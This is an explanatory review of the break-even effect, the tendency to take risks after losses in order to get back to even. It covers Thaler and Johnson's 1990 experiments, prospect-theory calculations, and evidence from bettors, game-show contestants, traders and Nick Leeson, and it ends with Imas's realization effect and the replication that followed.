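# The break-even effect: risk taking after losses to get back to even

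## What Thaler and Johnson found, and the theory behind it

The break-even effect is people's greater willingness, after losing money, to take a gamble that could win back the whole loss. The economist Richard Thaler and the marketing professor Eric Johnson named the effect in 1990, in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*. In the same paper, they named the house money effect, a greater willingness to gamble after a gain, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino.

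Researchers disagree about when the break-even effect occurs. Some think that losers in general gamble to get even, while others think that they do so only until they have to settle the loss. A third group suspects that much of what looks like the effect outside the laboratory is a response to incentives. For example, the owners of a failing bank may take a risky bet because they would keep the winnings and leave most of the losses to others. The dispute goes back to a few choices that Thaler and Johnson gave students, and to a theory of choice that almost explains them.

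### The standard that losers depart from

According to textbook decision theory, people should consider only what each option would add or take away from now on, which Thaler and Johnson call incremental outcomes. Money lost an hour ago is gone whichever option a person picks, so it is no reason to prefer one over another.

The one sound reason for a past loss to affect later choices is that it leaves a person poorer, and poorer people may be less able to bear risk. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) trace this idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that people are generally averse to risk and that the aversion shrinks as wealth grows. On Bernoulli's account, losing $30 should make someone very slightly more cautious, not bolder.

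### Prospect theory and mental accounts

Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed a different account of choice under risk, called prospect theory. Its central claim is that people do not think about small sums as changes to their total wealth. They count each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often their position at the moment of choosing. A curve called the value function then turns dollars into felt value. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so that the step from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the curve in 1992:

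- for a gain of x dollars, felt value = x^0.88
- for a loss of x dollars, felt value = −2.25 × x^0.88

The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, since it makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky report that most undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. The exponent of 0.88 produces the flattening, which favors the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. A large majority prefers $800 for sure to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. When the same sums are losses, a large majority prefers the 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. The gamble costs more on average, but the last $200 of a $1,000 loss hurts less than the first $200.

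This kind of risk seeking concerns future losses, and it carries over to past losses only if people fail to move their reference point after losing. *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) repeats a well-known example of a businessman who has lost 2,000 in a venture and must choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. His money and options are the same whether or not he has come to terms with the loss, but the formula scores the options differently. If he has come to terms with it, he is choosing between two gains, and the sure gain scores higher (about 437 against 402). If he has not, he adds the old loss to every outcome, so the sure gain leaves him 1,000 down and the gamble leaves him either level or 2,000 down. The gamble then scores higher (−904 against −982).

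Much therefore depends on whether people add an old loss to a new choice, and prospect theory does not specify when they do. Kahneman and Tversky found evidence that people often fail to combine outcomes. They gave 150 people two decisions at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were the most popular pair, chosen by 73%. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, although that pair is better in every respect. It gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, everyone picked the better one.

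Thaler's theory of mental accounting describes which outcomes people add together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining his Nobel prize, describes it as a theory of how people organize and evaluate their economic activities, simplifying them in systematic ways that can also lead to poor decisions. A mental account is a set of outcomes that a person adds up together and keeps apart from other money. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, give the standard illustration. People who have lost a $10 theatre ticket are less willing to buy another than people who have lost a $10 bill on the way to the theatre. Those who lost the ticket add the price of the new one to the price of the old one, so the play now seems to cost $20, while those who lost the bill don't count it as part of the price of the play. A gambler's evening can also be a mental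 account, and its balance at any moment shows how far the gambler is from even.

### The experiments

The idea came from a poker game. Summarist's *At the Poker Table*, a digest of a chapter in Thaler's memoir *Misbehaving*, describes low-stakes evenings with colleagues at Cornell. Players who were ahead seemed to treat their winnings as separate from their own money and to risk them more freely. Players who were behind liked long shots that might get them even, but avoided large bets that offered a more direct way to get even and could also have doubled their losses. Simple risk seeking in losses explains why these players liked the long shots, but not why they avoided the large bets.

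Thaler and Johnson wanted to reproduce this with MBA students and real money, but experimenters are supposed to pay their subjects, not take money from them. According to Summarist, they solved this ethical problem by setting the odds that each gamble would count towards a student's overall gain or loss. Students could then really lose money when they made a choice, but the experimenters controlled how often that happened.

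Thaler restated three of the problems in a 1999 review, *Mental Accounting Matters*, with the share of students who chose each option:

1. You have just won $30. Would you take a 50/50 bet to win or lose $9? 70% took it.
2. You have just lost $30. Would you take the same bet? 40% took it and 60% refused.
3. You have just lost $30. Would you rather have a 33% chance of winning $30, and otherwise nothing, or a sure $10? 60% chose the gamble.

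The first result is the house money effect and the third is the break-even effect. The second matters just as much, because it shows that losing did not make these students keen on gambling in general. The figures vary a little between accounts, but the direction is the same. Reading the Markets' *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a trader's blog post that quotes the 1990 paper, gives 77% for the first problem, about 70% for a break-even choice, and the same figure of 60% for refusing the bet after a loss.

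These are not large majorities. If the same students answered the second and third problems, as few as 20% of them may have both refused the bet and taken the break-even gamble, so most students may not have shown the full pattern. The three problems later failed to replicate. Li and Feldman note that several of the classic studies in Thaler's review did not report basic details such as sample size. When they calculated how many people they would need to detect each of 17 original results with 95% power, the largest number, 321, came from one of the problems about a prior loss. *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, a student paper, also criticizes the 1990 findings for relying on hypothetical surveys and small laboratory experiments.

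### What prospect theory predicts for the three problems

Prospect theory is easy to test here because its formula gives a score for every option. The only assumption needed is whether the students added the earlier $30 to the new outcomes or ignored it. The table shows the scores for both cases, using the stated probabilities without weighting them.

| Problem | Earlier $30 added in | Earlier $30 ignored | What most students did |
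| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Won $30: $9 bet or no bet | 19.8 against 19.9: refuse | −4.3 against 0: refuse | took the bet |
| Lost $30: $9 bet or no bet | −44.7 against −44.9: bet | −4.3 against 0: refuse | refused |
| Lost $30: 33% chance of $30 or sure $10 | −30.1 against −31.4: gamble | 6.6 against 7.6: take the $10 | took the gamble |

In the second problem, a student who adds in the old loss sees the bet as an even chance of ending $21 or $39 down. Under the formula, those outcomes score −32.8 and −56.5, an average of −44.7. Refusing leaves the student $30 down, which scores slightly worse at −44.9. A student who ignores the old loss sees an even chance of gaining $9 (scored at 6.9) or losing $9 (−15.6). The average is −4.3, which is worse than the zero for refusing. In the third problem, a student who adds in the old loss sees the gamble as a 33% chance of ending level, which scores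 zero, and a 67% chance of staying $30 down. Taking the sure $10 leaves the student $20 down.

Neither way of counting fits. Adding in the old loss gets the third problem right and the second wrong, ignoring it does the reverse, and both get the first one wrong. (Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of how people distort probabilities change the scores but do not reverse any of the six comparisons.)

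Some of these failures are more serious than others. With the earlier loss added in, the formula favours the $9 bet by only 0.2 points in 45. Both outcomes lie on the loss side of the curve, so loss aversion scales all the scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison, and the curve hardly bends over a range of $9. A student who followed the formula would be nearly indifferent, and a 40% acceptance rate is close to that. The gap between the first two problems is harder to explain. 70% took the bet after a gain and 40% after a loss, whereas prospect theory with the earlier outcome added in implies a small difference in the opposite direction. A later paper, *Closing a Mental Account*, describes the same conflict, associating prospect theory with more risk taking after a loss and less after a gain, and the house money effect with the reverse.

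### Quasi-hedonic editing

Thaler and Johnson proposed that people take some earlier outcomes into account and ignore others. Their editing rule describes how people combine earlier results with new ones before evaluating them.

The rule grew out of Thaler's earlier idea of hedonic editing, that people combine or separate events in whatever way makes them happiest. The best way depends on the shape of the value function. People should keep two gains separate, because gains of $30 and $9 score 26.9 separately and 25.1 as a single gain of $39. They should combine two losses, because losses of $30 and $9 score −60.4 separately and −56.5 combined. They should also combine a small loss with a bigger gain, but keep a small gain after a big loss separate, as a silver lining.

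Li and Feldman describe two ways Thaler and Johnson tested this. In one test, they asked people whether it would be better for two events to happen on the same day or two weeks apart. They expected people to want separate days for events they preferred to keep separate in their minds. In the other, they asked how much it would hurt to lose $9 after various earlier gains and losses. The results supported only part of the theory. People did set a new loss against an earlier gain, but they did not combine a new loss with an earlier loss, even though the formula predicted that doing so would hurt less. By Thaler's later account, people wanted their losses spread out as well as their gains. An earlier loss seems to leave people more sensitive to the next one.

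Hence "quasi-hedonic": people follow the happiness-maximizing rules for part of the time. The revised rule has three parts.

- People subtract a later loss from an earlier gain, so that until the winnings are gone it counts as winning less.
- They do not merge a later loss with an earlier loss. It hurts in full, on top of the first.
- They do set a later gain against an earlier loss if the gain could cancel it.

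Under this rule, the formula favors betting after the $30 win. Winning the bet adds a separate $9 gain, for a total score of 26.9, and losing it reduces the gain to $21, which scores 14.6. The average is 20.7, compared with 19.9 for refusing, so the student should bet. After the $30 loss, losing the bet adds a separate loss, for a total of −60.4. Winning it adds $9, which is too small to cancel the loss and so counts as a separate gain, for a total of −38.0. The average is −49.2, compared with −44.9 for refusing, so the student should refuse, this time by a clear margin. In the third problem, the sure $10 is also too small to cancel the loss and now counts separately, for a total of −37.3. The gamble still scores −30.1, so it is clearly the better choice.

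The rule gets all three right, but this is weak evidence for it. Thaler and Johnson built it after simple hedonic editing had failed, with roughly one part for each thing it had to explain, and the part about cancelling a loss comes close to restating the break-even effect. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016), in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, rightly describe the original pattern as dependent on context in ways that prospect theory does not address, but the rule mostly just lists those contexts. At least one of its predictions also depends on how probabilities are weighted. If a 50% chance of winning feels like 42%, as the 1992 estimates imply, the value of the bet in the first problem drops to 19.7 and the rule predicts that the student will refuse it.

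Later evidence for the house money half of the rule is mixed. Dan (2025), in *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, pooled 36 studies and found that unexpected or unearned money raised risk taking and spending by 0.37 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 in laboratories and 0.17 in field experiments, where it was not statistically significant. It also fell from 0.64 in studies published before 2009 to 0.18 in those published after 2020. These averages may overstate support for the original claim, because they include people who were simply given money. *Windfall Gains and House Money* finds that windfalls clearly increase risk tolerance, but that winnings from an earlier gamble do so much less consistently.

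Schneider and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation for the 1990 result, that winners may feel lucky. To separate luck from money, they gave students a long series of choices between hypothetical 50/50 gambles. They mixed in gambles with only positive outcomes for some students and only negative outcomes for others, so that everyone got the better of two outcomes about half the time, but some accumulated gains and others losses. On a common set of test gambles, students in the positive group took fewer risks and those in the negative group took more. This is the opposite of the house money effect and looks a lot like ordinary prospect theory with past outcomes added in. The experiment is weaker evidence about breaking even, because no student faced a particular loss that a particular gamble would have erased.

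### The risk of losing more

The two loss problems differ in whether a student can lose more money, as well as in the chance to get even. The $9 bet can leave a student $39 down, while the gamble in the third problem risks only the sure $10 and so cannot add to the earlier loss. A student who could not bear a further loss might well refuse the $9 bet and accept the other gamble, even with no special feeling about getting back to zero. The ordinary value function already favours the gamble in the third problem once the earlier loss is added in.

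A cleaner test would vary only whether the prize covers the loss. Students who had lost $30 would choose between a sure $10 and a gamble. For some, the gamble would be a 40% chance of $25, and for others it would be the usual 33% chance of $30. Both gambles are worth about $10 on average, and neither risks a further loss. When the earlier loss is included, the formula gives them almost the same score, −30.6 for the $25 gamble and −30.1 for the $30 gamble. If many more students took the gamble that reached $30, that would be good evidence of a special liking for breaking even, which the original three problems cannot provide.

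The risk of a further loss also matters when applying the result outside the laboratory, where people usually have to risk more money for a chance to get even. Suppose someone who is $30 down can bet another $30 at even odds. Under quasi-hedonic editing, winning scores zero and losing scores twice the original pain, so the average equals the pain of walking away, and the rule favors neither choice. Thaler and Johnson's example of how losing racegoers might get even late in the day is a $2 bet at 15 to 1, which could win back the same $30 while risking much less. At fair odds, this bet still scores slightly worse than walking away (−46.0 against −44.9), unless the bettor treats the 6% chance of winning as though it were about 8.5% or more. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would be enough to make the long shot attractive.

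## The view that losers gamble to get even: bettors, contestants and traders

### Racetracks

The racetrack example predates the experiments. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky remarked that bettors turn increasingly to long shots during a racing day, and suggested that people who had not adapted to their losses might be responsible. Because the track keeps a share of all the money bet, most bettors are behind by the last race, and it is their last chance that day to get even.

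A bettor who is $30 down can try to win it back by betting $2 at 15 to 1 instead of risking another $30 at even money. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the long shot's 1 in 16 chance is weighted like a probability of about 15%. Under Thaler and Johnson's editing rule, the long shot then scores −41.8, going home −44.9 and the even-money bet −52.0. For someone who had not lost anything, the same long shot would score about −0.6, slightly worse than not betting, so on these estimates the earlier loss makes the long shot the better choice.

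Some early studies seemed to confirm the last-race effect. At most tracks the odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse, so long shots pay less than they should when bettors bet heavily on them. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) cites three small studies, from 1956, 1977 and 1982, in which the return on moderate long shots fell in the last race. Snowberg and Wolfers's own data covered all 6.4 million starts in American horse races from 1992 to 2001. Returns in the last race differed slightly from returns in other races, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suhonen, who analyzed the odds in Finnish harness racing, found no convincing end-of-day effect either.

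Bettors back long shots too heavily throughout the day. In the American data, bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. This is weak evidence about losers, because people who are level or ahead may make the same mistake. A taste for risk or a misjudgment of probabilities could explain the bias, but Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudgment better explained the prices of more complicated bets, such as picking the first two horses in order. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) offers a still simpler explanation, showing that the bias can arise just because some bettors trust the odds that the track predicts before betting opens.

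A defender of the break-even effect can reply that a real change in how losers bet could easily fail to show up in pooled odds. The money in the last race comes from winners and late arrivals as well as losers, and shrewd bettors may back the favorites that others neglect.

*Are Longshots Only for Losers?* reports three laboratory experiments that simulated a day at the races. In each round, participants chose between a long shot and a safer bet. They picked the long shot more often in the last round, but largely regardless of whether they were behind. Perhaps people just like to finish the day with a chance of a big win. So even if bettors at a real track clearly favored long shots more in the last race, that would not show that losses were the cause.

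### What individual bettors do after losing

Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, avoided the problem of pooled odds by following individual bettors. They used records from Finland's online horse betting monopoly for ten races on one day in August 2012. They measured risk by the variance of a person's bets in each race, or how widely the possible results were spread.

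Bettors took less risk after losing. *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (Saastamoinen and Suhonen, 2018), a companion paper on the same 5,217 people, gives separate estimates for experienced and inexperienced bettors. Being €30 down was associated with a variance about 23% lower for experienced bettors and 13% lower for inexperienced bettors, though the second figure is less certain.

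Suhonen and Saastamoinen also found a preference for breaking even, which is compatible with reduced risk taking after losses when risk is measured by variance. At fair odds, a stake of s at odds of O to 1 has a variance of s² × O. The $30 bet at even money has a variance of 900, the $2 bet at 15 to 1 has a variance of 60, and Thaler and Johnson's $9 bet, which most students refused after a loss, has a variance of 81. To win back a loss of L, a bettor must stake L/O, which gives a variance of L²/O, so longer odds mean less risk by this measure. In a press release, *Losses reduce subsequent risk taking among bettors* (2017), Suhonen points out that racegoers, unlike most stock investors, can cut their stakes and still choose odds that would bring them back to even.

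Online sports bettors show a similar split between stakes and odds. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, describes research by Kristle Romero Cortés and colleagues on a year of betting by nearly 25,000 Australians. After a losing day they moved to longer odds without staking more, and after a winning day they staked 41% more. They were also about 7% more likely to bet on the day after a loss than after a day without bets, but the increase after a win was slightly larger, so this may only show that betting days come in clusters.

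Other work casts doubt on the idea that losers keep raising their stakes. Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues (2025), in *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking Anomalies*, tracked 4,120 Australian bettors week by week. People who bet heavily tend to lose heavily and to bet heavily again the following week, which can look like loss chasing even if the loss has no effect on them. Once Gainsbury and colleagues controlled for the previous week's stakes, losses made people more likely to bet again but reduced the amount they staked. When they split the sample by neighborhood disadvantage, only bettors from the most disadvantaged areas cut their stakes significantly, perhaps partly because they lacked money.

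Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, in *Intelligence, conscientiousness and extraversion moderate the house money effect*, followed 11,220 Finnish men who bet on horses. Their median daily stake was €26.47 after a winning day and €18.55 after a losing one, against €18.70 overall, so the typical stake rose after a win but hardly changed after a loss. The men also waited an average of 18 days to bet again after a losing day, compared with 6 after a winning day. These results don't rule out chasing losses within a single day or among the minority with gambling problems, but most losing bettors in these studies did not bet more to get their money back.

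The narrower claim, that losers look for a cheap way to get even, has better support. It also matches the 1990 experiments, in which students refused an ordinary bet after losing but accepted one that could cancel the loss. But choosing longer odds doesn't show that a bettor is trying to get even, since someone who wants more excitement for the same money would also choose them. If bettors care specifically about getting even, their bets should tend to offer winnings that just cover their losses.

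### Contestants playing for fortunes

Researchers also can't observe what racetrack bettors believe about each horse's chances. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem, Baltussen and Thaler, 2008) avoids this problem by studying a television game in which everyone knows the probabilities.

In the Dutch version, 26 closed briefcases contain sums from €0.01 to €5,000,000. The contestant picks one, then opens six others, whose prizes are then out of the game. A "banker" offers a sure sum for the contestant's briefcase. A contestant who refuses must open more briefcases before the next offer, and after nine refusals gets whatever is in the chosen briefcase. The first offer is usually under 10% of the average remaining prize, but offers are close to 100% by the last rounds. Opening a briefcase with a large prize is bad luck because it lowers the average and therefore the next offer.

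Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, where the average prizes at the start were roughly €400,000, €25,000 and €100,000. In each round they classified contestants as unlucky, lucky or neutral based on the prizes that remained. They also had students play the game in a classroom for real but much smaller sums. The table shows how often each group accepted the banker's offer from the second round on.

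| Players | After bad luck | Neutral | After good luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Students, small stakes | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Unlucky contestants were the least willing to stop in every case, even though the banker tended to make them better offers relative to the remaining prizes. Lucky contestants also took more risk than the neutral group, consistent with the house money effect.

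An unlucky contestant is also playing for less money, and people may worry less about risk when less is at stake. The classroom games were meant to test this explanation. One group of 40 students played for an average prize of about €40 and another for about €400. If smaller sums made people bolder, the first group should have held out longer, but both groups stopped at round 6.9 on average. Falling from €400 to €40 during a game seems to affect people differently from starting at €40. Post and colleagues also mention a different reading of the show by Bombardini and Trebbi, who found that contestants on the Italian version were nearly indifferent to risk at small stakes and averse to it at large ones. A theory without a break-even effect would predict much the same behavior.

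A Dutch contestant called Frank turned down €75,000 after six rounds, when his remaining prizes averaged €102,006. He then opened the briefcase containing €500,000, and the average fell to €2,508. He refused €2,400, then €3,500 when the average was €3,343. With only €10 and €10,000 left, he refused a sure €6,000 and won €10.

Post and colleagues explain such choices with a reference point that adjusts slowly. Under prospect theory's usual formula, a person with no history of bad luck who is offered an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000 should accept any sure sum above about €44,000. Someone who still regards €75,000 as the normal result sees €25,000 as a loss and €75,000 as only breaking even, and should accept only a sure sum of more than €52,000.

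This is not quite the break-even effect, however, because no contestant lost their own money, and Frank's last gamble could win him only the largest prize left, which was far below the €75,000 he had refused. The formula does not fully explain his choice either. If his reference point was €10,000, the gamble was worth about as much to him as a sure €5,500. If it was still €75,000, the gamble was worth only about €5,000, because the value curve is almost straight that far from the reference point. By the formula, he should have taken the €6,000 in either case. He may have felt an extra pull towards the last big prize, or he may have liked risk. Only Frank and one other of the 51 Dutch contestants got as far as a ninth offer, and the other contestant accepted it. The averages in the table are better evidence than Frank's choice. They show that people take more risks after disappointment, which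 is a broader claim than that they want to get back to where they started.

In Robert Gertner's 1993 study of another American game show, *Card Sharks*, the size of contestants' bets depended on what they had won that day, but not on what they had won on earlier days. This suggests that such accounts may stay open for only a day, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's assumption that racegoers want to be even by the end of the day, although Gertner's finding is about winnings rather than losses.

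### Professional traders

Professional traders make risky choices every day, often with their own income at stake, so they should have good reason to ignore past losses. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) studied traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who were trading for their own accounts. They compared traders' profit or loss in the morning with the risk they took that afternoon. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon.

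Losing traders bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those prevailing before, and the prices they set reversed significantly faster than those set by other traders. This suggests that they had no good reason for taking the extra risk, such as an unusually good opportunity after lunch, because prices based on good information should have lasted. The Chicago study is therefore the best evidence that the urge to recover losses can affect experienced people and cost them money.

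Part of the pattern may have a less psychological explanation. A trader may have trouble getting out of a losing position and carry it into the afternoon without newly deciding to gamble. Some traders with a good morning may also go home early or trade less, which would make the losers look bold by comparison. CFA Institute (2005), in a digest of the study, also describes the opposite prediction, that traders who have made money will take more risk because they credit their own skill or are playing with their profits.

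Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2010) studied the market for options on Taiwan's main stock index, including the market makers, who stand ready to buy from and sell to everyone else. They found above-average risk in the afternoon after morning gains, and the pattern appeared in all three types of market makers' accounts. *Prior Trading Outcomes and Subsequent Portfolio Risks* looked at the stock portfolios of Taiwanese securities dealers from 1996 to 2013 and found no significant change in risk after losses of any size.

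The results from Chicago and Taiwan conflict less than they seem to. In *Deal or No Deal*, both good and bad luck made contestants bolder than the neutral group. If the same is true of traders, comparing winners with losers shows only which effect is stronger in a given market, which could depend on how firms pay their traders or how closely they monitor them. A fairer test would compare both groups with traders who had broken even that morning. Even so, these studies don't establish that professionals in general take more risk after losing.

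### Get-even-itis

Investors call the reluctance to accept a loss "getevenitis". A Wikipedia article, *Disposition effect*, traces the word to *The Art of Selling Intangibles*, a 1982 manual for stockbrokers by Leroy Gross. The economists Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman took it up in their work on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. PBS's *The Disposition Effect* explains the effect's name as shorthand for a "predisposition to get-even-itis."

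The habit costs investors money, as PBS explains. They pay tax on the winners they sell, and because share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for a while, those winners often keep rising while the losers keep falling. But keeping a losing share differs from seeking out a new gamble, because it requires no action and the investor may sincerely expect the share to recover. Get-even-itis is therefore only loosely related to what Thaler and Johnson's students did, although in both cases people give too much weight to the purchase price or starting balance.

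### Rogue traders

The break-even effect seems most obvious in traders who hid a loss and then multiplied it. One was Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. The 1995 report on the bank's failure by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision shows how his losses grew.

In July 1992, Leeson opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for trading errors, and used it to keep losing trades out of the results that London saw. The account had lost £2 million by the end of that year, £23 million a year later and £208 million by the end of 1994, while Leeson reported healthy profits to his superiors. He needed cash to support the hidden positions, and raised some of it by selling options on the Nikkei, the main Japanese share index. Buyers paid him upfront, but he stood to lose heavily if the index moved sharply.

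On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and the following week the Nikkei fell steeply. Leeson responded by buying huge numbers of Nikkei futures, which would pay off if the index recovered, but it did not recover enough. By 27 February the account had lost £827 million, three-quarters of it in the previous two months, and Barings had collapsed.

Leeson may well have felt that he was doubling his bets to get back to zero, but his case is very weak evidence about people in general, because successful gambles of this kind rarely come to light. Suppose a trader with a hidden loss bets the amount of the loss at even odds, and doubles the bet each time it fails. With enough money for five bets, the trader gets back to even 31 times out of 32 and probably never faces an inquiry. One time in 32, all five bets fail and the loss grows to 32 times its original size. Traders who own up to a small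 loss don't become famous either. So we can't tell from the known cases how often losers gamble, or whether they do so more often than traders who are ahead.

Leeson also had a reason to gamble that the students in 1990 did not. Admitting a loss of £23 million would have exposed the concealment and ended his career, and he could hardly be punished ten times as severely for losing ten times as much. The bank would bear most of any further loss, so even someone who didn't care about breaking even might have kept gambling.

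His trades also differed from the gambles that the students and online bettors favored, which could cancel a loss without making it much worse. Selling options, as he did, is nearly the reverse, since it usually brings in modest sums but risks an occasional huge loss. That is an odd choice for someone who only wants a long shot at getting even, but it makes sense for someone who needs cash this month to keep a secret.

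## The view that it depends on whether the loss is settled, and the replication record

Nick Leeson never had to settle the losses in account 88888 as long as it stayed hidden. The economist Alex Imas thinks that whether a loss is settled also affects how much risk ordinary people take afterward, and that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. *Closing a Mental Account*, a 2021 paper by Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber, lists several studies in which people took more risk after losing and several in which they took less. Even in similar markets, Coval and Shumway found that futures traders took more risk after losses, while Frino and colleagues reported the opposite.

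### Paper losses and realized losses

In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) proposed that people's response to a loss depends on whether it is still on paper. A paper loss is a running balance that could still change, while a realized loss is money the person has already paid. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized loss of the same size, and called this difference the realization effect.

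His explanation combines prospect theory with mental accounting. While a loss is only on paper, the mental account stays open and the reference point stays where the person started. A further loss then hurts less than a fresh one would, and a win could erase the whole loss. Paying the loss closes the account and moves the reference point down to the person's new position. The person then judges the next gamble from zero, with loss aversion fully discouraging the risk.

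Suppose someone has lost $1 three times and can now stake another $1 for a one in six chance of getting back $7. Using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, including their probability weights, betting scores −4.7 and stopping scores −5.9 while the $3 loss is unsettled, so the person should bet. Once the person has paid the $3, betting scores −0.4 and stopping scores zero, so the person should stop.

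### Imas's experiment and its replication

Imas used this lottery in his first experiment. Participants received an envelope of cash. In each of four rounds, they decided how much to stake, up to a limit, and the experimenter rolled a die. Participants whose lucky number came up got back seven times their stake, and everyone else lost theirs. The average return was about 17%, so anyone who didn't mind risk should have staked the maximum every time.

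After the third round, participants in one condition settled up. Losers handed over what they owed from the envelope, and winners collected their winnings. In the other condition, no money changed hands until the end. Imas focused on the 53 of 81 participants who had lost all three rounds. In the fourth round, those with a paper loss raised their stakes by an average of $0.23, while those who had settled cut theirs by an average of $0.15.

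The higher stakes are not quite a break-even effect, because nobody needed to bet more to get even. A winning stake brought a profit of six times its size, so someone who had lost three equal stakes could win back twice the loss by staking the same amount again. *Wealth effects and exchange media*, an economics paper that builds on Imas's work, describes the distinction between paper and realized losses as an important driver of "the break-even effect versus its reverse". That claim goes further than this experiment can support, because the experiment measured people's general appetite for risk and not whether they were trying to break even.

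Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people in Mannheim. Each received €8 and could stake up to €2 a round. They chose the sample size to give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They also looked at people who were ahead after three rounds, and ran two further experiments with different lotteries. The table shows how average stakes changed between the third and fourth rounds, in dollars for Imas and euros for the other experiments.

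| Experiment | Earlier result | People | Change if on paper | Change if realized | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imas, 1 in 6 chance | Loss | 53 | +0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Merkle, 1 in 6 chance | Loss | 115 | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Merkle, even chance | Loss | 37 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Merkle, 5 in 6 chance | Loss | 70 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Imas, 1 in 6 chance | Gain | 24 | +0.47 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
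| Merkle, 1 in 6 chance | Gain | 71 | +0.13 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Merkle, even chance | Gain | 57 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Merkle, 5 in 6 chance | Gain | 134 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the original lottery, the difference after losses was less than half as large as in Imas's data and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Merkle and colleagues call the evidence mixed. When they pool both data sets, they get a strongly significant difference of 0.24, but if chance inflated the original result, it also inflates this average.

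The increase in risk taking after a paper loss, the finding that matters most for the break-even effect, failed to replicate. People hardly raised their stakes after a paper loss, and the new data are inconsistent with an increase as large as Imas's. Those with a paper loss staked €0.82 on average in the last round, compared with €0.98 in the first, so they were, if anything, a little more cautious than before they had lost anything. People did take somewhat less risk after settling a loss.

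After a loss was settled, people staked €0.68, significantly less than the €0.90 they had staked in the first round. Settling the loss therefore didn't seem to reset their reference point. If it had, they should have staked about as much as before. This result is closer to Thaler and Johnson's idea that an earlier loss makes the next one hurt more.

The evidence for gains is a little stronger. In the replication, people took significantly more risk after a paper gain than after a realized one, and Merkle and colleagues found the same difference when they reanalyzed Imas's data. People also seemed to treat paper gains as house money. Of the 12 people whose gains were small enough that they could stake more than they had won, 11 did not. The realization effect may therefore have more to do with how people treat winnings than with a wish to recover losses.

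### What counts as settling

Handing over cash is an unusually clear way to settle a loss. Merkle and colleagues also ran the experiment online, where participants settled by typing the word "closed". They replicated the effect when they copied Imas's online version exactly. A modest change to how the instructions connected the last round with the first three affected whether people who had settled took more or less risk. If a small change in wording can do this, it will often be hard to say in advance whether a real loss is open or closed.

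*The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (2021) tests the realization effect using the records of individual slot-machine players. It treats a player's balance as a paper outcome during a casino visit and as realized once the player leaves. This division is sensible, but players who leave also get time to calm down and perhaps to find more money, so comparing one visit with the next can't isolate the effect of realizing the outcome.

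### Whether the gamble has to be a long shot

The die lottery is positively skewed, meaning that it offers a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a small loss. Merkle and colleagues suspected that the realization effect depended on this skew, because a large possible win almost always gives losers a chance to get even. They tested this with two other lotteries, one with an even chance of returning 2.33 times the stake and one with a 5 in 6 chance of returning 1.4 times the stake. Both had the same average return as the die lottery, but a win was much less likely to cover earlier losses. As the table shows, there was little sign of a realization effect in either.

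They conclude that the effect requires positive skewness, which is plausible, but these experiments can't establish it. Only 37 people in the even-chance experiment had losses after three rounds, and the reported statistics imply a 95% range of about −€0.22 to €0.38 for the difference between paper and realized losses. That range includes the €0.16 from the first replication and an effect as large as Imas's. Stakes were also much higher from the start. In the 5 in 6 lottery, people with a paper loss were already staking €1.67 of a possible €2, so many of them had little room to bet more.

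A small comparison within the even-chance experiment comes closer to testing the break-even effect. The most anyone could win in the last round was €2.66. Among the 22 people with paper losses, those who could still get even raised their stakes by €0.11 on average, while those who had lost too much to do so cut theirs by €0.38. The difference is consistent with the break-even effect, but it was not statistically significant. People who had lost more than €2.66 had also usually been making large bets, so they had more room to cut back.

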